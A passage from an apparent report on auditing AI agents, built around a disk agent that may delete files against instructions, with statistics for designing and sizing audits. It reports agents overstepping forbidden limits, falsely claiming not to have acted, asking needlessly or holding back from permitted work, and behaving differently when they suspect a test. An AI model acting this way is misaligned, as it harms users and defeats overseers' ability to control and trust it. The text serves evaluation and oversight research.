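Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They used 60 scenarios where a tool call would work but a policy forbade it. In 16 scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it. Mistral Small 3.2 did the same in 35, and Gemma 3 in all 60. These figures come from the probabilities the models gave to each action, and no model carried out any of the actions.

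The researchers then altered the models' internal states. Changes that strongly pushed the judgement towards "block" had less than 11 per cent as much effect on the choice of action as changes aimed at the action itself. But writing a "block" verdict into the prompt strongly shifted the models' preferences. A separate checker that gives its verdict to the agent may therefore help, even though the agent's own verdict is poor evidence of what it will do.

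Only some models show the gap. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six recent models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a Salmonella culture among items to put in a fridge meant for reagents. The models chose the harmful action in 14 per cent of cases when answering questions in chat and 47 per cent when controlling a simulated robot arm. They had flagged the hazard first in 73 per cent of all the unsafe episodes. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, while GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 together showed no measurable rise. DeepSeek had looked as safe as the GPT models in chat, so an auditor could not have predicted from its answers how often it would act unsafely with the robot arm.

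### Varying one night

An audit of the disk agent should therefore give it a copy of the order system, its usual tools and harness, and a disk that really fills. The auditor can vary whether the principal is reachable, whether a backup exists, and whether the instruction was written with the emergency in mind. Combining these conditions gives eight versions of the scenario, and for each condition, four pairs of versions differ only in that condition.

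Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a deviation. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a permitted tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. In 18 of 21 comparisons, the models used the risky tool more often when the permitted one had failed permanently than when it would work after a wait. Similarly, an agent might wait for a principal who is ten minutes away but not for one who is asleep.

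The right behaviour depends on which disposition the developer wanted. The last column of the table assumes that the agent has the 20-minute clause set out earlier and that the clause's conditions hold, unless the instruction in that row replaces the clause.

| Version of the night | Ask first | Act and explain | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal answers the phone | Ask and follow the answer | Ask and follow the answer | Ask and follow the answer |
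| Nobody answers, no backup | Keep trying, delete nothing | Delete only if the evidence is strong enough | May delete eligible files |
| Nobody answers, backup exists | Keep trying, delete nothing | Delete at the last safe moment and report | May delete eligible files |
| The instruction says to hold even if orders are lost | Delete nothing | Delete nothing | Delete nothing |
| The instruction already allows deleting old exports | Delete without asking | Delete without asking | Delete without asking |

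Only the second and third rows distinguish between the dispositions, so an audit without them could not show which one the agent has. An agent trained to ask should hold off on deleting whether or not a backup exists. If it deletes more often when there is a backup, it is weighing the consequences for itself, and the developer has trained something closer to acting and explaining. An auditor could wrongly give the agent credit for this, because a backup does make deletion much safer.

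The test in the last row detects needless asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a good way of penalising both holding back when the agent should act and acting when it should hold back. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, and gives credit only for getting both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25 per cent. The best of 17 models scored 59.5 per cent. On average, models were right in 80.6 per cent of the cases where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should hold back. An auditor should publish both rates as well as the combined score, because a principal may consider one error much worse than the other.

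The audit should also continue after the agent asks. The simulated principal should sometimes agree, sometimes refuse, and sometimes approve something different, such as moving the files. In a separate study of standing policies, Pochampally denied permission in 268 runs, and no model took the forbidden action.

### Checking an explanation

An audit of explanations has to start from the server's logs. Suppose an agent deletes files against its instructions on ten nights and accurately reports what it did on nine of them. An auditor who reads only the reports will find nothing wrong, because the tenth night appears only in the logs.

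For each deviation, the auditor can list beforehand what the principal would need to know: which instruction the agent broke, which files are gone, whether anyone can restore them, what the agent tried first, and any evidence that the files mattered. The score is the share of these facts that the agent's report includes. Evidence that the files mattered deserves its own score, because an agent could list all 212 files correctly and leave out that somebody opened one of them last week.

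Liu and colleagues show why an audit has to start with the log. In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs where it could have changed something. Someone who read only the final message would have counted these runs as successes.

The auditor can easily measure how long the agent took to report by using the server's clock, and should compare that delay with how long the damage stays repairable. A report after six hours may be fine if the backup lasts 30 days, but useless if the server overwrites deleted files within an hour.

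Human reviewers must judge whether the deletion was justified, and they are likely to be swayed by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this effect in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor chose to perform a heart operation that could lengthen a patient's life and relieve his pain but carried a small risk of killing him. People rated the decision as better when told the patient survived than when told he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

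Reviewers of the disk agent should therefore see a case file that stops at 03:49, just before the deletion. It should contain the instruction, the forecast, the call records and everything the agent had learned about the exports. Each reviewer decides what the agent should have done before learning what it did. Some case files should come from nights when the agent held off deleting, or reviewers will soon guess that every one ends in a deletion. The auditor can also measure the bias by telling a second group of reviewers that a department needed the deleted files, and a third that nobody did. If the groups judge the same evidence differently, the company can't rely on its ordinary reviews, where everyone knows the outcome.

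*The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, supports this focus on the decision. It recommends that evaluators reconstruct how an agent received, interpreted and acted on evidence, to tell reliable compliance from runs that happened to end safely.

The outcomes still matter, but only for checking whether the agent's confidence is accurate. If it says that exports are 80 per cent likely to be disposable, about 80 per cent of them should be. After 50 such deletions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell 80 per cent from 70. Deleting is worth 2 more than holding at 80 per cent, and 2 less at 70. After 200 deletions, the margin falls to between five and six points.

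### Counting exceptions

An audit of standing permission would start by counting how often the agent uses it. If real emergencies arise once in 1,000 tasks, a set of 10,000 tasks should contain about ten. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in only about 5 per cent of such sets, so 40 uses would mean that emergencies are more common than the company thought or that the agent is applying the permission too broadly.

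The second number is the share of uses that a review upholds. A program can check most of the disk permission's conditions: the age of each file, the free space, the calls, and whether anyone had renewed the permission. A person only has to check the rest, such as whether the agent ignored an email about the auditors. If the agent used the permission 40 times and the review upheld 38, the agent is following the clause, but the exception has become routine. If the agent used it only five times and the review rejected three, either the agent misreads the clause or the clause is unclear.

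Careless reviewers could also uphold a high share of uses, and reviewers may become careless if there are too many exceptions to examine, as there were in the Norwegian hospital. The auditor can test the review by adding a few invented uses that break the clause. If reviewers uphold those too, the share they uphold can't be trusted. The auditor should also search the logs for deletions that the agent never reported as uses of the permission, since a count of reported uses would miss them.

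Pochampally's study of standing policies gives some idea of what a good result looks like. Models from five families acted without approval in 2 of the 600 cases where the policy required it. When the policy allowed them to act, they did so in 73.5 per cent of cases. The shortfall came mostly from faults in the test, where three of the 12 task templates left out the text of a message the agent was supposed to send. Without those three templates, the figure was 95.3 per cent.

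### How many cases are enough

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is about 5 per cent, which is the basis for the earlier figure of 300 cases. An auditor can divide three by the number of runs to estimate the highest violation rate consistent with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence.

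A run is evidence of how an agent handles a situation only if that situation arises during the run. Filing 10,000 invoices without incident doesn't show how an agent would handle a full disk. If emergencies arise once in 1,000 tasks, the numbers are as follows.

| Emergencies seen, with no violation | Highest violation rate still plausible | Ordinary tasks needed to see that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
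| 30 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |

A company that tries an agent for 1,000 tasks has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no emergency. An agent that behaves perfectly for 10,000 tasks might still break the rule in a quarter of emergencies. Small samples also make reviews of standing permission uncertain. If a review upholds nine uses out of ten, the true share could be as low as about 61 per cent.

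Pochampally's 268 denials came from only 12 task templates, repeated across models and trials, so the runs may not be independent. If they are, the method Pochampally used puts the violation rate below about 1.4 per cent. If every run of a template would turn out the same way, there are effectively only 12 cases, and the rate for new kinds of task could be as high as 22 per cent. The right upper limit is presumably somewhere between the two. An auditor should therefore spread the runs over as many different emergencies as possible.

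No company will wait for 300,000 tasks, so most of the emergencies in an audit will have to be staged.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a staged emergency may behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each closed-weight family, the newest model did best.

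The evidence is mixed on whether models that can spot a test when asked also behave differently because of it. When Qi and colleagues told models they were being evaluated, this tended to reduce false reporting and use of the risky tool, but only weakly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

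Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of tests are hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified 5,000 units in the model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when it wrote remarks such as "This appears to be a test". Holding those units at their usual level almost eliminated the remarks, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same units' direct contribution to refusing. The intervention had therefore partly damaged the model's ability to refuse, so the fall in refusals does not show that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

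A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models act more safely even if they never mention a test. An auditor therefore can't just discard the runs in which the agent says it suspects a test and trust the rest.

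An audit could badly underestimate how often an agent breaks the rule if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent never deletes without approval when it suspects a test, but does so in 10 per cent of the emergencies it believes are real. If it suspects 95 per cent of staged emergencies, it will take about 15 out of 300 to be real and delete without approval in one or two of them. In more than one in five such audits, the auditors would find no violations and conclude that the rate was below 1 per cent.

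Suspicion that a test is simulated can also increase measured misbehavior. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

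The best remedy so far is to build tests from real work. The same paper describes replaying real sessions with the test added at the end, or having a new model continue real conversations. With the second method, models showed about as much awareness of testing as they do in ordinary use. Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one, because models that faced the danger immediately had often suspected a test. For the disk agent, the auditor could replay a real night's maintenance from the company's logs and let the disk begin to fill after several hours.

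The auditor can then count how often the agent mentions being tested, both in the audit and in its normal work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and treats a high rate in the evaluations as a sign that they were unrealistic. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive because, as the report points out, a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

### Which disposition is easiest to check

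Asking first is the easiest disposition to check for overreach, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a deletion was wise, only whether it was approved. A program can compare the files on the server before and after the night's work and look for an approval recorded before each loss. Searching only for the delete command would miss files that the agent emptied or overwrote. The program can run on every real night, so the company depends less on staged emergencies that the agent might recognise. Counting unnecessary questions takes more judgement, but the principal can mark them as they arrive.

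A standing permission is nearly as easy to check if it depends on things like file dates, free space and call records. But a program can't check most cases under a clause as broad as "delete whatever is least valuable".

Acting and explaining is the hardest disposition to audit. A program can confirm that the report arrived promptly and that its list of files is complete. But reviewers who know the company and don't know the outcome have to judge whether the deletion was justified, and the agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Testing the agent's confidence takes about 200 comparable deletions. If one task in 1,000 is an emergency, collecting that many would take at least 200,000 tasks, and the company would have to let the agent keep deleting files during that time without knowing whether the agent's judgement was good.
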